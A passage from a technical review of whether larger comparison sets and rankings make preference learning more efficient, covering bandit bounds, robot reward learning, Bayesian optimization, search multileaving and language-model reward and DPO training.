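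3. A set's score times its size is the amount by which the ranking reduces the uncertainty. The reductions get smaller as the learner's knowledge improves, so their sum over all rounds is at most of order d, up to a logarithm. With k answers in each round, the average score is then at most of order d/(Tk).
4. The score is on the scale of a squared uncertainty, so the typical uncertainty is of order √(d/(Tk)). Multiplying by √d gives the gap.

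The main term of the guarantee is therefore of order

d/√(Tk)

up to logarithmic factors. T and k appear only as a product, which is the total number of answers shown. Twice as many answers per round have the same effect on this term as twice as many rounds.

Choosing prompts at random adds an error of order 1/√T, which does not shrink as k grows. This error is smaller than the main term as long as k is below d², which is 25 for five features.

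Lee and colleagues also prove that no learner can guarantee a gap smaller than order d/(k√T). This differs from the main term by a factor of √k. Here is the number of rounds each formula gives for five features and a gap of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Set size | Main term for M-AUPO | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,250 | 625 |
| 5 | 500 | 100 |
| 10 | 250 | 25 |

The lower bound is probably the loose one. If no feature vector is longer than 1, T rankings of k answers carry less than Tk units of information, or less than Tk/d per coefficient on average. The standard error of a typical coefficient is then at least √(d/(Tk)), and the combined error over d coefficients is about d/√(Tk), which matches M-AUPO's main term.

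The difference comes from a step in the lower-bound proof that counts the full contribution of all k answers for each of the k picks, giving k² contributions per ranking. Weighting each answer by its chance of winning the pick would reduce the count to about k and raise the lower bound to match the main term up to logarithms. On this reasoning, larger sets cut the number of rounds by a factor of order k, not k².

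The same approach works for one kind of regret. In a variant of M-AUPO, every set includes the answer the learner currently estimates to be best, and regret measures only how far the best answer in the set falls short of the best available answer. The main term of this regret is of order d√(T/k), so larger sets reduce it. With five features and 10,000 rounds, the formula gives about 350 for pairs and 160 for sets of ten. This is the weak regret from the opening section, which does not penalize the learner for adding poor answers to a set, so the result does not extend to a service where every bad answer shown harms users.

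### How many rounds the guarantee needs

M-AUPO's guarantee has a second term, which shrinks faster than the main one but starts out enormous. It is of order d²k⁴e^(6B)/T for whole rankings and d²e^(6B)/T for broken pairs, where B is an upper limit on the length of the coefficient vector. The guarantee does not show a benefit from larger sets until the main term is the larger of the two. With five features and B = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, this takes the following number of rounds:

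| Set size | Whole rankings | Broken pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 billion | 8 million |
| 5 | 8 trillion | 20 million |
| 10 | 4,000 trillion | 41 million |

Breaking a ranking of two options into pairs changes nothing, so the 250-fold difference in the first row comes entirely from the proofs. The theorem for rankings broken into pairs also assumes at least e^(k²/d) rounds, which is about 150 for sets of five but 485 million for sets of ten, so the last figure in the table is too low.

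The second term comes from what Lee and colleagues call warm-up rounds, in which the learner's estimate for some pair of answers is still very uncertain. The proof assumes the largest possible loss in each of these rounds. M-AUPO itself runs the same way in them as in any others.

The exponential factor accounts for very lopsided comparisons, which carry little information. Raising B from 1 to 2 multiplies every figure in the table by about 160,000. Moving this factor into the second term was still an improvement, because in Zhu and colleagues' bound for whole rankings, a factor of e^(4B) multiplies the main term and remains however much data is collected.

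The extra k⁴ for whole rankings comes from two cautious choices that a better proof might avoid. The proof uses a stricter definition of a warm-up round when k is large, and it assumes that a ranking may carry as little as 1/k² of the information in a comparison.

The guarantee for rankings broken into pairs looks much stronger but is less secure, because the proof treats all the pairs from one ranking as independent. When the answers are equally good, accounting for the dependence between pairs would widen the margins of error by a factor of 1.4 for sets of five and 1.9 for sets of ten, and cancel most of the gain from larger sets. The gain probably survives, because the proof understates it elsewhere. It assumes only that a large set scores as high as the best pair, although the score usually rises as M-AUPO adds answers.

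### What happened in shorter runs

In simulations, larger sets helped long before the guarantee would apply. Lee and colleagues used 100 prompts with 100 possible answers each, five features and a coefficient vector of norm 1. They ran M-AUPO for 200 rounds with sets of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10 answers, and averaged the results over 20 runs. The gap fell as the sets grew, both when M-AUPO learned from whole rankings and when the rankings were broken into pairs.

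At 200 rounds with sets of five, the second term of the theorem's bound is about 50 for broken pairs and 31,500 for whole rankings. The gap cannot exceed 2 in this problem, so the bound is uninformative. The main term alone gives 0.16, and the measured gaps were 0.02 and 0.04.

They also ran M-AUPO on 5,000 questions from Nectar and 5,000 from TREC-DL, a collection of search queries with 100 candidate answers each. They used 2,048 features from Gemma, a small language model. The judge was a reward model, a network trained to predict people's preferences, and they treated its scores as the true rewards. These scores may not be a weighted sum of Gemma's features, so this is a harder test than the simulation. Over 20,000 rounds and ten runs, the gap again fell as the set size rose from 2 to 3, 5 and 7.

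The table compares M-AUPO with three other ways of choosing which options to show. The simulation used sets of five, while the tests on real questions used sets of three and split each ranking into pairs. Lee and colleagues rescaled the results for the two datasets, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Method | Simulation, whole rankings | Simulation, broken pairs | TREC-DL | Nectar |
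|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-AUPO | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Random sets | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Favourite and one random answer | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| DopeWolfe | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.23 |

These figures are averages over all rounds so far, including the early ones when the policy was poor, so the final policies were probably better than the averages in the table.

Randomly chosen sets also did better as k grew, so part of the benefit of larger sets does not depend on choosing them carefully. Careful choice matters more when most answers are uninformative. In another simulation, the features of most answers were almost unrelated to the reward, and random sets did much worse than M-AUPO.

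DopeWolfe's poor results are not fair evidence against optimal design, because the method was designed for a single prompt. In these tests it planned for each prompt separately, so it could not share what it learned between them. On the real questions, it also considered at most 1,000 candidate sets at each step. In a simulation with only one prompt, it did slightly better than M-AUPO but was much slower. With sets of ten, it took 331 seconds for 200 rounds, compared with 7 seconds for M-AUPO with whole rankings and 1.3 seconds with broken pairs.

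In the simulation, splitting rankings into pairs worked better than using whole rankings, even though whole rankings carry more information. Lee and colleagues attribute this to errors from approximating the whole-ranking score with a few random rankings. If so, whole rankings did worse because of how M-AUPO chooses its sets, not how it learns from the replies.

M-AUPO does not always show as many answers as it is allowed to. In the simulation, it reached the limit when that was ten or lower, but with a limit of 50 it showed about 19 answers when learning from whole rankings and 22 when the rankings were broken into pairs. On Nectar, which has seven answers to each question, it could have shown all seven but showed an average of 4.8.

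Under Plackett–Luce, adding an answer to a full ranking never reduces the information, but M-AUPO rejects the answer if it lowers the set's average score. The proof requires only that the set score at least as high as the first pair, so M-AUPO could add more answers without weakening the guarantee. This would probably work better when the goal is to save rounds and the number of answers the judge has to rank doesn't matter.

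## What have experiments with robots and search engines found?

In these experiments, learners usually needed fewer questions when they showed the judge more options at once, and the pattern of the gains mostly fits the theory for the kind of answer the judge gave. But all the tests of set size used simulated judges, and some of the largest gains come from studies that changed both how the learner chose its options and how many it showed.

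### Teaching a robot from rankings

A formula for how a robot should behave is hard to write down, so some researchers let the robot learn one from people's preferences. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) show the judge several trajectories, which are short recordings of the robot's movements. The reward is again a weighted sum of features. For a simulated car, the features are its distance from the centre of the lane, its speed, its heading and its distance from other cars.

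The learner keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights. For each question, it looks for trajectories whose comparison would rule out as much of this distribution as possible, even if the judge gives the least informative answer.

One of their experiments used this driving task and a lunar-landing task, with 25 questions in each run and eight runs per condition. The judge saw three or five trajectories and either named the best or ranked them all. Palan and colleagues measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true weights. Rankings clearly did better than best-only answers in both tasks and with both set sizes. Ranking three trajectories did as well as naming the best of five. These results imply that five trajectories were better than three for either kind of answer.

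The table shows what theory predicts for a judge who sees equally good options and for one who never errs:

| Answer | Pair-equivalents, equally good options | Bits, error-free judge |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Best of five | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Ranking of three | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Ranking of five | 5.4 | 6.9 |

Both columns put the answers in the right order, but the second fits the tie better. In that column, a ranking of three is only 11% more informative than the best of five, compared with 46% in the first. This is plausible because the learner looks for trajectories that differ a lot, which a judge seldom confuses. The experiment didn't test pairs, so it doesn't show how many questions larger sets save over pairs.

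Another of their experiments does seem to compare pairs with sets of three, but it also changes which options the judge sees. The learner starts with a demonstration, in which someone steers the robot through the task. (In the simulations, a planning program did this.) The ordinary method then asks about pairs of new trajectories. A variant called Iterated Correction adds the best trajectory so far, beginning with the demonstration, and asks for a ranking of all three. Here is how many questions the ordinary method needed to match ten questions with Iterated Correction:

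| Task | Poor demonstration | Good demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | well over 25 | about 20 |
| Lunar landing | about 20 | about 15 |

The difference in the last cell was not statistically significant. Since a ranking of three is worth about 2.3 pairwise comparisons, the extra option and the ranking could together explain most of the savings. But the gain was larger when the demonstration was poor, which set size alone would not explain. Palan and colleagues suggest that improvements on a good demonstration would resemble it, so a learner that searches for varied trajectories is less likely to generate them.

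The demonstration itself saved at least as many questions. With one demonstration, ten pairwise questions did as well as 30 without one in the driving task, 35 in lunar landing and 20 in a task where a robot arm reached for a target.

Palan and colleagues also tested their method with 15 people and a real robot arm, but this study used only pairs. Several participants complained that the computer took around 45 seconds to generate each question. Asking fewer questions, each with more options, would reduce the total wait unless the larger sets took proportionally longer to generate.

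### Finding the best design by preference

Suppose an animator wants to make a cloud of particles look like fire by adjusting five settings. The animator cannot score each version reliably but can say which of several looks best. Preferential Bayesian optimization is a family of methods for this kind of search. The learner assumes that versions with similar settings are about equally good, and uses the animator's answers to predict how good every possible version is and how uncertain each prediction is. A formula called an acquisition function then determines which versions to show next.

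Two studies varied the number of options while keeping the acquisition function the same, and their results seem to disagree. In *Preferential Batch Bayesian Optimization*, Siivola, Dhaka and colleagues (2020) tested sets of two to six options with winner feedback, using six standard mathematical test functions and real data on preferences for sushi and sweets. They found no clear difference between set sizes when they averaged over ten runs.

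But they plotted progress against the total number of options shown, not the number of questions. Showing 60 options takes 30 questions with pairs but only 10 with sets of six. If progress is the same at that point, the larger sets have cut the number of questions by two-thirds.

Even that threefold reduction in questions is weak evidence of how much the learner found out from the answers, because Siivola and colleagues measured progress by the best option shown so far, whether or not the learner could identify it. A learner that showed random options and ignored every answer would get the same reduction, because it would try three times as many options per question.

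Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, ran a better test for this purpose because they counted questions and scored the learner on the option it would recommend at the end. They used six problems with four to seven settings each, including the particle animation, the design of a car cab and a choice among 100 kinds of sushi. A simulated judge followed the Plackett–Luce model and named only the winner. For the animation, they fitted a model to 100 comparisons made by people and used it to supply the judge's true values.

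Each run began with four random questions per setting, followed by 150 questions that the learner chose. Astudillo and colleagues averaged over 50 or 100 runs, depending on the problem. Their method needed fewer questions to reach a given accuracy with sets of four than with pairs. Going from four options to six helped less, and less consistently. They show the gains as curves and do not report how many questions were saved.

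The pattern matches the theory for winner feedback. When the options are equally good, picking the best of four gives 50% more information than a pairwise comparison, but picking the best of six gives only 11% more than picking the best of four. Astudillo and colleagues contrast their result with the marginal benefit that Siivola and colleagues found, but much of the disagreement is probably because one group counted questions and the other counted options.

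### How qEUBO chooses its options

Astudillo and colleagues' method, qEUBO, chooses the set of options with the highest acquisition function, which is the expected value of the best option in the set. Suppose the learner knows that option X is worth 5, while each of several other options is equally likely to be worth 3 or 7. If it shows X with one of these, the best option in the set is worth 7 half the time and 5 otherwise, or 6 on average. Showing X with an option known to be worth 5.5 would give an average of only 5.5, so the learner prefers the uncertain option.

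Increasing the number of uncertain options next to X from one to three raises the expected value of the best option from 6 to 6.75. Adding two more raises it only to 6.94, a quarter of the first gain.

If the judge never errs, a learner with one question left does best to show the set with the highest expected best value, because the judge will identify the best option in the set and the learner can then recommend it. A judge who errs will sometimes name a worse option. Astudillo and colleagues use an earlier result to bound the average loss from such errors under Plackett–Luce. The bound is 0.28λ for a pair, 0.60λ for a set of four and 0.81λ for a set of six, where λ is the difference in value at which the better of two options wins about 73% of the time. Errors can therefore offset more of the benefit as the set grows.

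In separate tests with pairs, every method did worse when the judge's error rate for good options rose from 10% to 30%. None of the study's experiments varied the error rate and the set size together. Theory suggests that larger sets would help more with an accurate judge, since an error-free judge's choice of the best of four options can carry two bits of information, twice as much as a choice between two.

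A poor choice of options can matter more than the size of the set. qEI, a popular alternative to qEUBO, scores options only by their improvement over the best one found so far. Once that option's value is well known, including it again adds little to the score, so qEI stops testing new options against it. Astudillo and colleagues construct a problem with four options in which qEI keeps comparing two uncertain options and never determines whether either beats the best one so far, no matter how many comparisons it makes. In a simulation with a similar starting point, qEI stalled while qEUBO continued to improve.

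Choosing a large set can also take a lot of computation. *Efficient Exploration in Binary and Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2021) describes a method that combines the option with the highest predicted value with a group of challengers. It picks the challengers that maximize the total uncertainty over all pairs in the set, but this becomes impractical to compute as the set grows.

### Does a full ranking help find the best design?

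Siivola and colleagues also compared naming only the winner of a set with ranking the whole set. With sets of four, the choice between the two made less difference than the choice of acquisition function. They concluded that naming the winner is sufficient, since it takes less work and performs almost as well.

One reason for this is that most of the extra information in a full ranking concerns the order of the losing options, which matters little if they are far from the best. When four options are equally good, a full ranking gives as much information as 3.8 pairwise comparisons, while picking only the winner gives as much as 1.5. The judge was also quite accurate, with random errors of only 5% of the range of values. Because the progress measure counts an option as soon as the learner shows it, rankings could not help by improving the final recommendation.

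In the robot experiments, by contrast, the aim was to learn all the weights in the reward. Even the order of two bad trajectories is useful for this, because it shows how much the judge cares about speed compared with distance from other cars. This is probably why rankings gave a clear advantage.

Siivola and colleagues' methods did less well on real data, where all of them barely beat random search, apparently because the recorded features explained too little of people's preferences. The researchers doubt that larger sets would solve this problem.

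### Many search engines on one page

Search engines offer an easy way to compare several options at once, because users provide the feedback by clicking. The options are rankers, which are programs that order search results. In team draft, a common way of interleaving two rankers' results on one page, the rankers take turns adding their highest result that is not yet on the page. A click counts for the ranker that added the result. According to Brost and colleagues, interleaving needs 10 to 100 times less data than scoring each ranker separately.

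Multileaving does the same with three or more rankers. Suppose rankers A, B, C and D fill a page, and the user clicks two results from A, one from B and none from C or D. A then beats the other three, and B beats C and D, which makes five pairwise results. If the user had only named A as the winner, there would be three.

Some methods get even more information from each click. The method Brost and colleagues used scores every ranker by how highly it would place the clicked results, even if another ranker added them. One page can then yield a comparison for every pair of rankers, or 45 comparisons for ten rankers. These comparisons overlap, as the pairs from a ranking do, but they still provide much more information than a single winner.

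### How much did regret fall?

Brost and colleagues compared their multi-dueling algorithm with three algorithms that compare two options at a time. Their first tests used artificial options instead of search results. In each round, every option shown received a random score around its true value, and the learner saw which option scored higher in each pair. In one test, the best option beat each of the others about 66% of the time.

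The multi-dueling algorithm had the lowest regret in all 15 tests. With 51 or 201 options, its regret was at most a tenth of the best pairwise algorithm's.

The gain can be so large because Brost and colleagues average regret over the options shown. In the earlier four-option example, a full ranking gave the same summed regret as pairs but half the averaged regret. With n options, all but one of them equally weak, the same calculation lowers averaged regret by a factor of n/2:

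| Number of options | Predicted reduction in averaged regret | Predicted reduction in summed regret |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3-fold | none |
| 51 | about 25-fold | none |
| 201 | about 100-fold | none |

Brost and colleagues then used four collections of real search queries, with relevance ratings for the results. Each ranker ordered the results by a single feature, such as how many important pages linked to them. The researchers simulated clicks from a user who reads down the page, is more likely to click relevant results and may stop early. The multi-dueling algorithm's regret was about a third of the best pairwise algorithm's on the collection with 136 rankers, and between a tenth and a hundredth of it on the others. When they varied the number of rankers from 10 to 145, its regret over five million rounds hardly changed, while that of the pairwise algorithms rose.

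Larger sets also seemed to make the learner less sensitive to noisy clicks. Brost and colleagues simulated three kinds of user, from the most accurate to the noisiest. Regret for the pairwise algorithms roughly doubled with each increase in noise. For the multi-dueling algorithm, it doubled with the first increase and then stayed the same.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of set size. The multi-dueling algorithm also has its own rule for choosing options, and it adds some unlikely candidates to each set to rule them out early. To separate the effect of set size from that of the selection rule, the researchers would have to run the same algorithm with sets limited to two options.

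Sui and colleagues show that the rule for choosing options can make a large difference. They compared SelfSparring with Brost and colleagues' algorithm and another multi-option method, using 16 options and sets of four. SelfSparring had much lower regret on the artificial options. It also did better on 50 random groups of 16 rankers from the same collection of 136, with team-draft multileaving and simulated users who clicked accurately. All three methods could show more than two options, so these results come from how the methods choose options and learn from the feedback, not from a difference between pairs and larger sets.

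### Testing many small changes at once

Multileaving can also help improve a single ranker. Modern search systems combine dozens or hundreds of features, which need good weights. An older method makes a random change to the weights, interleaves the changed ranker with the current one and uses the clicks to decide whether to move the weights in that direction. In *Multileave Gradient Descent for Fast Online Learning to Rank*, Schuth, Whiteson and colleagues (2016) test several changes on the same page instead.

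This helps because the best of several random changes is usually better than one random change. If the effects of the changes follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and clicks always identify the best ranker, trying nine changes at once gives 3.7 times as much improvement per page as trying one, and trying 99 gives 6.3 times as much. Noisy clicks would reduce both figures.

### When the page gets too crowded

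Brost and colleagues' simulated users saw only ten results per page, so the rankers had to share ten places however many took part. This can change which ranker appears to be best. To measure the effect, Brost and colleagues multileaved 3, 10 or 100 rankers on 3,000 pages and counted how many of them seemed to beat the true best ranker. For the collection with 136 rankers, the averages over 30 runs were:

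| Simulated users | 3 rankers | 10 rankers | 100 rankers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0% | 0% | 9.2% |
| Intermediate | 0% | 0% | 15.2% |
| Noisiest | 0% | 6.8% | 41.3% |
| Noisiest, one ranker removed | 0% | 2.9% | 2.7% |

Brost and colleagues traced the problem to one ranker that orders results only by how often earlier users clicked them. It is very good at finding one or two relevant results, so it does well against one other ranker, when it supplies half the page. When 100 rankers share the page, it has no click records for most of the results and cannot order them.

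The odds of this ranker beating another therefore depend on how many other rankers share the page, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. On this collection, the multi-dueling algorithm lost its advantage over the best pairwise algorithm when users were noisiest. When Brost and colleagues removed the ranker, the multi-dueling algorithm had the advantage with all three kinds of user.

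## Does comparing more responses help train language models?

Language models usually improve when they learn from more responses per prompt, but few experiments show that comparing more responses at once is the reason. In most experiments, the multi-way method also gets more labels or responses than the pairwise baseline.

Developers can use multi-way data in two ways. They can train a reward model on rankings, then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Or they can skip the reward model and train the language model directly on sets of better and worse responses.

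### How InstructGPT used rankings

OpenAI used a reward model to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, because this produced comparisons faster than showing two at a time. The researchers then split each ranking into pairs, which gave 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine.

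When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all the prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning it learned the training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. The researchers attribute this to the strong correlation between pairs from the same ranking. By the formula for equally good options, the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine contain only as much information as 12.3 independent comparisons. Each of the nine responses also appears in eight pairs, so after shuffling, training could update the reward model on the same response up to eight times. This model was already prone to overfitting when it saw its data more than once.

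The researchers solved the problem by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together. The reward model processed each response once, and all the pairs contributed to the same update. A batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs. Grouping the pairs this way took much less computation and made the reward model considerably more accurate on comparisons it had not been trained on. Because the improvement came from the grouping, it is not evidence that rankings are better than separately judged pairs.

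Their loss, the quantity that training minimizes, averages over the pairs from each prompt. A ranking of nine responses therefore counts as much as a ranking of four, although it carries about 3.2 times as much information when the responses are equally good. Giving longer rankings more weight, as Hajek and colleagues do, would probably have used them better.

### When larger sets mislead the reward model

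Training on larger sets can also make a reward model less accurate. In an experiment from *RLHF and IIA* (2023), a reward model picked the preferred response about 70% of the time after training on sets of two responses, but less than 50% after training on sets of four. Most of the simulated judges preferred GPT-4's responses to GPT-3.5's, yet the reward model trained on sets of four tended to score the GPT-3.5 responses higher.

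The "IIA" in the title is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which fails when a set contains near-copies. Suppose 60% of judges prefer GPT-4's style and 40% prefer GPT-3.5's, and each judge picks a favourite from three similar GPT-4 responses and one GPT-3.5 response. The 60% split evenly among the GPT-4 responses, so each of those wins 20% of the time, while the GPT-3.5 response wins 40%. A reward model that assumes Plackett–Luce would rate the GPT-3.5 response twice as good as each GPT-4 response.

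Full rankings would avoid this error if the learner broke them into pairs. Judges who like GPT-4's style would rank all three of its responses above the GPT-3.5 response, so each of the three would beat it in 60% of their comparisons.

### What a reward model learns from best-of-N pairs

Many developers use a larger set of responses only to find a good pair to train on. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses to a prompt, where N is the comparison set size k. A judge picks the best response, and the reward model learns from that response paired with a rejected one.

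In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) worked out what reward a model learns from such pairs, assuming that the judge never errs. In practice, the rejected response is either the worst in the set or a random one from those not chosen as best. The mathematics is simpler if the rejected response comes from outside the set, so they start with two idealized designs. One pairs the best response with a fresh random response, and the other pairs it with the worst response from a fresh set.

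The analysis relies on an earlier theorem from *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026). By this theorem, if the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent, the pairs follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and a response's weight is the probability of drawing it as the chosen response divided by the probability of drawing it as the rejected one.

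Call these two probabilities c and r. The data contain "A chosen, B rejected" in proportion to c(A) × r(B), and the reverse in proportion to c(B) × r(A). The odds in favour of A are therefore c(A)/r(A) divided by c(B)/r(B), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with weights c/r.

To apply this to best-of-N pairs, let F be the share of the language model's responses that are worse than a given response. That response is the best in its set only if the other k − 1 are all worse, which has probability Fᵏ⁻¹. If there are many possible responses, the learned rewards are then, up to a constant:

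- (k − 1) ln F, when the rejected response is a fresh random one
- (k − 1) ln(F/(1 − F)), when it is the worst of a fresh set

Both rewards rank the responses correctly, but they depend only on a response's percentile, not on how much better it is than the others. Increasing k also widens all the differences in reward, so the rewards for the same two responses would be much further apart in a model trained on sets of 16 than in one trained on pairs.

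When both responses come from the same set, the chosen one is always better. Because no pair contradicts the true order, the reward model can keep improving its fit by exaggerating the differences, up to the limits of the model. Pukdee and colleagues prove that as k grows, the rewards from the practical designs approach those from the idealized ones.

### Why the best set size depends on the number of labels

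Larger sets have one clear advantage. They widen the margin, which is the difference in learned reward between two responses, so the reward model can make larger errors and still get the order right. But they also make the comparisons less varied, because the chosen response is nearly always a very good one. The table shows both effects when the rejected response is a fresh random one:

| Set size | How often a 90th-percentile response beats a median one | Chosen responses from the worse half |
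|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 25% |
| 4 | 85% | 6% |
| 8 | 98% | 0.4% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 0.002% |

Pukdee and colleagues measure the variety of training pairs by what they call connectivity. It is low when two reward models could agree on nearly all the training pairs and still disagree about the pairs that matter later. With sets of 16 responses, the training pairs hardly ever show one mediocre response beating another, so the reward model has little data for telling them apart. If the best response in each set is paired with the worst, very large sets yield the same pair repeatedly.

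Margins grow in proportion to the set size k, while connectivity can shrink exponentially as k increases. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend large sets when labels are scarce and small sets when they are plentiful.

The first test of this used artificial data with 16 options and averaged the results over 20 runs. With few labelled pairs, larger sets gave higher accuracy. From 8,192 pairs onwards, sets of two did at least as well as larger sets, and at 131,072 pairs they were up to ten percentage points more accurate than sets of eight.

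They also trained reward models on responses that the language model Llama 3.1 8B wrote to real prompts, with another reward model as the judge. Larger sets again helped most when labels were scarce. With more labels, small sets did as well as larger ones, but no better. Accuracy was the same with 2,048 choices from sets of 16 as with 8,192 choices from sets of two.

Sets of 16 therefore needed a quarter as many rounds as pairs. Picking a winner was worth more than the limit of two pairwise comparisons because this judge never contradicted itself, so each choice from a set of k could carry the full log₂ k bits.

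The sets of 16 required fewer labels but twice as many responses, 32,768 compared with 16,384 for the pairs. If the judge works through pairs, the larger sets also require more comparisons, because finding the best of 16 takes 15 comparisons, or about 30,700 for the whole dataset. Pukdee and colleagues state that a knockout tournament can find the best of N responses in at most log₂ N comparisons, but log₂ N is the number of stages. The larger sets save labelling time only if the judge can pick the best of 16 in less than four times as long as it takes to pick the better of two.

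The mix of candidates matters as well as their number. In theory, the margin between two responses is wider when more of the candidates fall between them in quality. Pukdee and colleagues tested this with 512 pairs from sets of four. On a dataset about harmful responses, accuracy rose when they added more low-scoring candidates and fell substantially when they added more high-scoring ones. The low-scoring candidates probably helped because many of them fell between harmful and acceptable responses.

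Comparing many similar responses may not help much. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports that reward models learned more from comparing responses to two different prompts than from comparing two responses to the same prompt. The advantage was greatest when the responses to each prompt were very similar.

### Training directly on rankings

*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, removes the separate reward model. The method comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), and it treats the change in a response's probability during training as its reward:

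reward of y = β ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

Here π(y) is the language model's current probability of giving response y, π₀(y) is that probability before training, and β is a constant. DPO puts these rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the language model to make the judge's choices as probable as possible. A response's reward rises only if its probability does, so training makes the preferred responses more probable.

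The same paper extends this to rankings by using the Plackett–Luce formula instead. Suppose β = 1, and training has made A three times as likely as before and B twice as likely, and has left C unchanged. Their weights are then 3, 2 and 1, and the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 1/3, as in the opening example. If the judge named only the winner, the loss uses only the probability of the first pick. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives this version, which compares one preferred response with several rejected ones.

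Learning from a ranking as a whole is not always best. In *LiPO* (2024), every method trained on the same lists of eight responses, and the pairwise methods used all 28 pairs from each list. The Plackett–Luce loss, which uses the whole ranking, scored 88.3 and 67.1 on two measures of quality. A loss from search-engine ranking that weights some pairs more than others scored 90.6 and 68.3. Most methods did better with lists of more than two responses, but only the weighted loss improved reliably as the lists grew longer.

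*Beyond Pairs* (2026) replaces the ranked list with a graph of preferences, so the responses do not have to be in a strict order. This method, GraphDPO, did better than pairwise DPO and listwise methods on mathematics and programming problems.

"Listwise" does not always refer to rankings. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a method that learns from a numerical reward for each response, not from a judge's ordering. With two responses, its loss is still closely related to DPO's.

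### Training on sets of good and bad responses

Sometimes a judge can only sort responses into good and bad, for example by checking whether each one solves a mathematics problem. In *Multi-Preference Optimization*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) developed a loss for such sets, MPO, which maximizes the good responses' share of the total weight. If the weights are 3, 2 and 1, and A and B are the good responses, this share is 5/6.

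That value, 5/6, is the probability that a Plackett–Luce judge would pick either A or B as the single winner. The probability that A and B would take the top two places is only 7/12. The loss therefore doesn't require both A and B to have higher weights than C. Weights of 4.9, 0.1 and 1 would also give 5/6, even though B is far below C.

Gupta and colleagues tested several losses on two small language models. The table shows how often an automatic judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of a reference model, with an adjustment for length:

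| Training method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 16.6% | 16.9% |
| One good response against several others | 15.2% | 17.3% |
| MPO | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| MPO, with extra weight on unusually good or bad responses | 20.3% | 20.1% |

Comparing one good response with several others did worse than DPO on six of the eight measures in this experiment, so adding rejected responses alone was not enough. Sets with several good responses did better.

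Gupta and colleagues report a larger gain in a second experiment, in which the language models wrote five responses to each prompt. A reward model scored the responses, and MPO compared the top two with the bottom two. On the same measure, Llama 3 scored 49.0% with MPO and 40.3% with DPO. But the DPO figure comes from an earlier paper, so other differences in training may explain part of the gap. In a more controlled test, only the number of responses MPO used varied, and performance rose steadily as that number increased from two to eight.

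*GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) compared four set-based losses under the same conditions, including MPO and a loss that averages DPO over every pair of a good and a bad response. For models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, each set had eight good and eight bad responses. All four did better than DPO with one pair per prompt. This suggests using more responses matters more than the exact form of the loss.

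Stable training also required an extra term that directly raises the probability of the good responses. Without this term, a model can satisfy a comparison by making the good response less likely, as long as the bad one becomes even less likely.

Large sets also use a lot of memory, because the update for each response depends on the rewards of all the others. Leng and colleagues first calculate the rewards and work out how strongly to raise or lower each response's probability. They then keep these strengths fixed and process the responses separately. This produces the same update as processing them together, but memory use hardly depends on the size of the set.

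### Lists of images

Developers also use preference data to train image generators. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) presents LAIR, a listwise method for diffusion models, which create images by removing noise step by step. LAIR uses a dataset with about a million pairwise comparisons but only about 59,000 different prompts. Wang and colleagues collected all the images for each prompt into a list and scored them with an existing reward model. Lists had up to 30 images for the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and up to 10 for the newer SDXL.

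LAIR turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, then subtracts the average share. Shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three images become about +0.27, −0.03 and −0.23. Training then makes the generator better at removing noise from the first image, leaves it almost unchanged on the second, and makes it worse on the third. A penalty on large changes gives each image a finite target, whereas pushing two images further apart always lowers a pairwise loss.

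On a test of whether images match detailed descriptions, LAIR raised the older generator's score from 42.4 to 51.4. A pairwise method, Diffusion-DPO, reached 43.3. But LAIR also used the reward model's scores instead of the dataset's preference labels, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of longer lists.

Wang and colleagues tested list length separately on 100 prompts. The average score from the reward model used in training was 21.89 with lists of two and 21.95 with lists of up to 30. The whole method raised this score by about 0.75 on the full set of prompts, so longer lists account for less than a tenth of the improvement.

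They also varied what LAIR learned about each list:

| Information about each list | Score from the training reward model | Score from a separate reward model |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 21.24 | 0.17 |
| Order of the images | 21.73 | 0.58 |
| Winner only | 21.94 | 0.78 |
| Full scores | 21.99 | 0.81 |

Knowing only the winner gave more than 90% of the improvement. The full order did worse, which is surprising because it includes the winner. The likely reason is that LAIR requires numbers, so Wang and colleagues replaced the ranks with equally spaced scores. This spacing is arbitrary and can give a mediocre image nearly the same score as the best one, so the result is a poor guide to how much information a ranking contains.

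### What explains the gains?

Multi-way training can do better than pairwise training because it has more labels, more responses, a greater contrast between good and bad responses, or a better loss. Few studies change only one of these. Most studies also use a reward model as the judge, which makes extra labels easy to get, so researchers have little reason to keep the number of labels equal for both methods.

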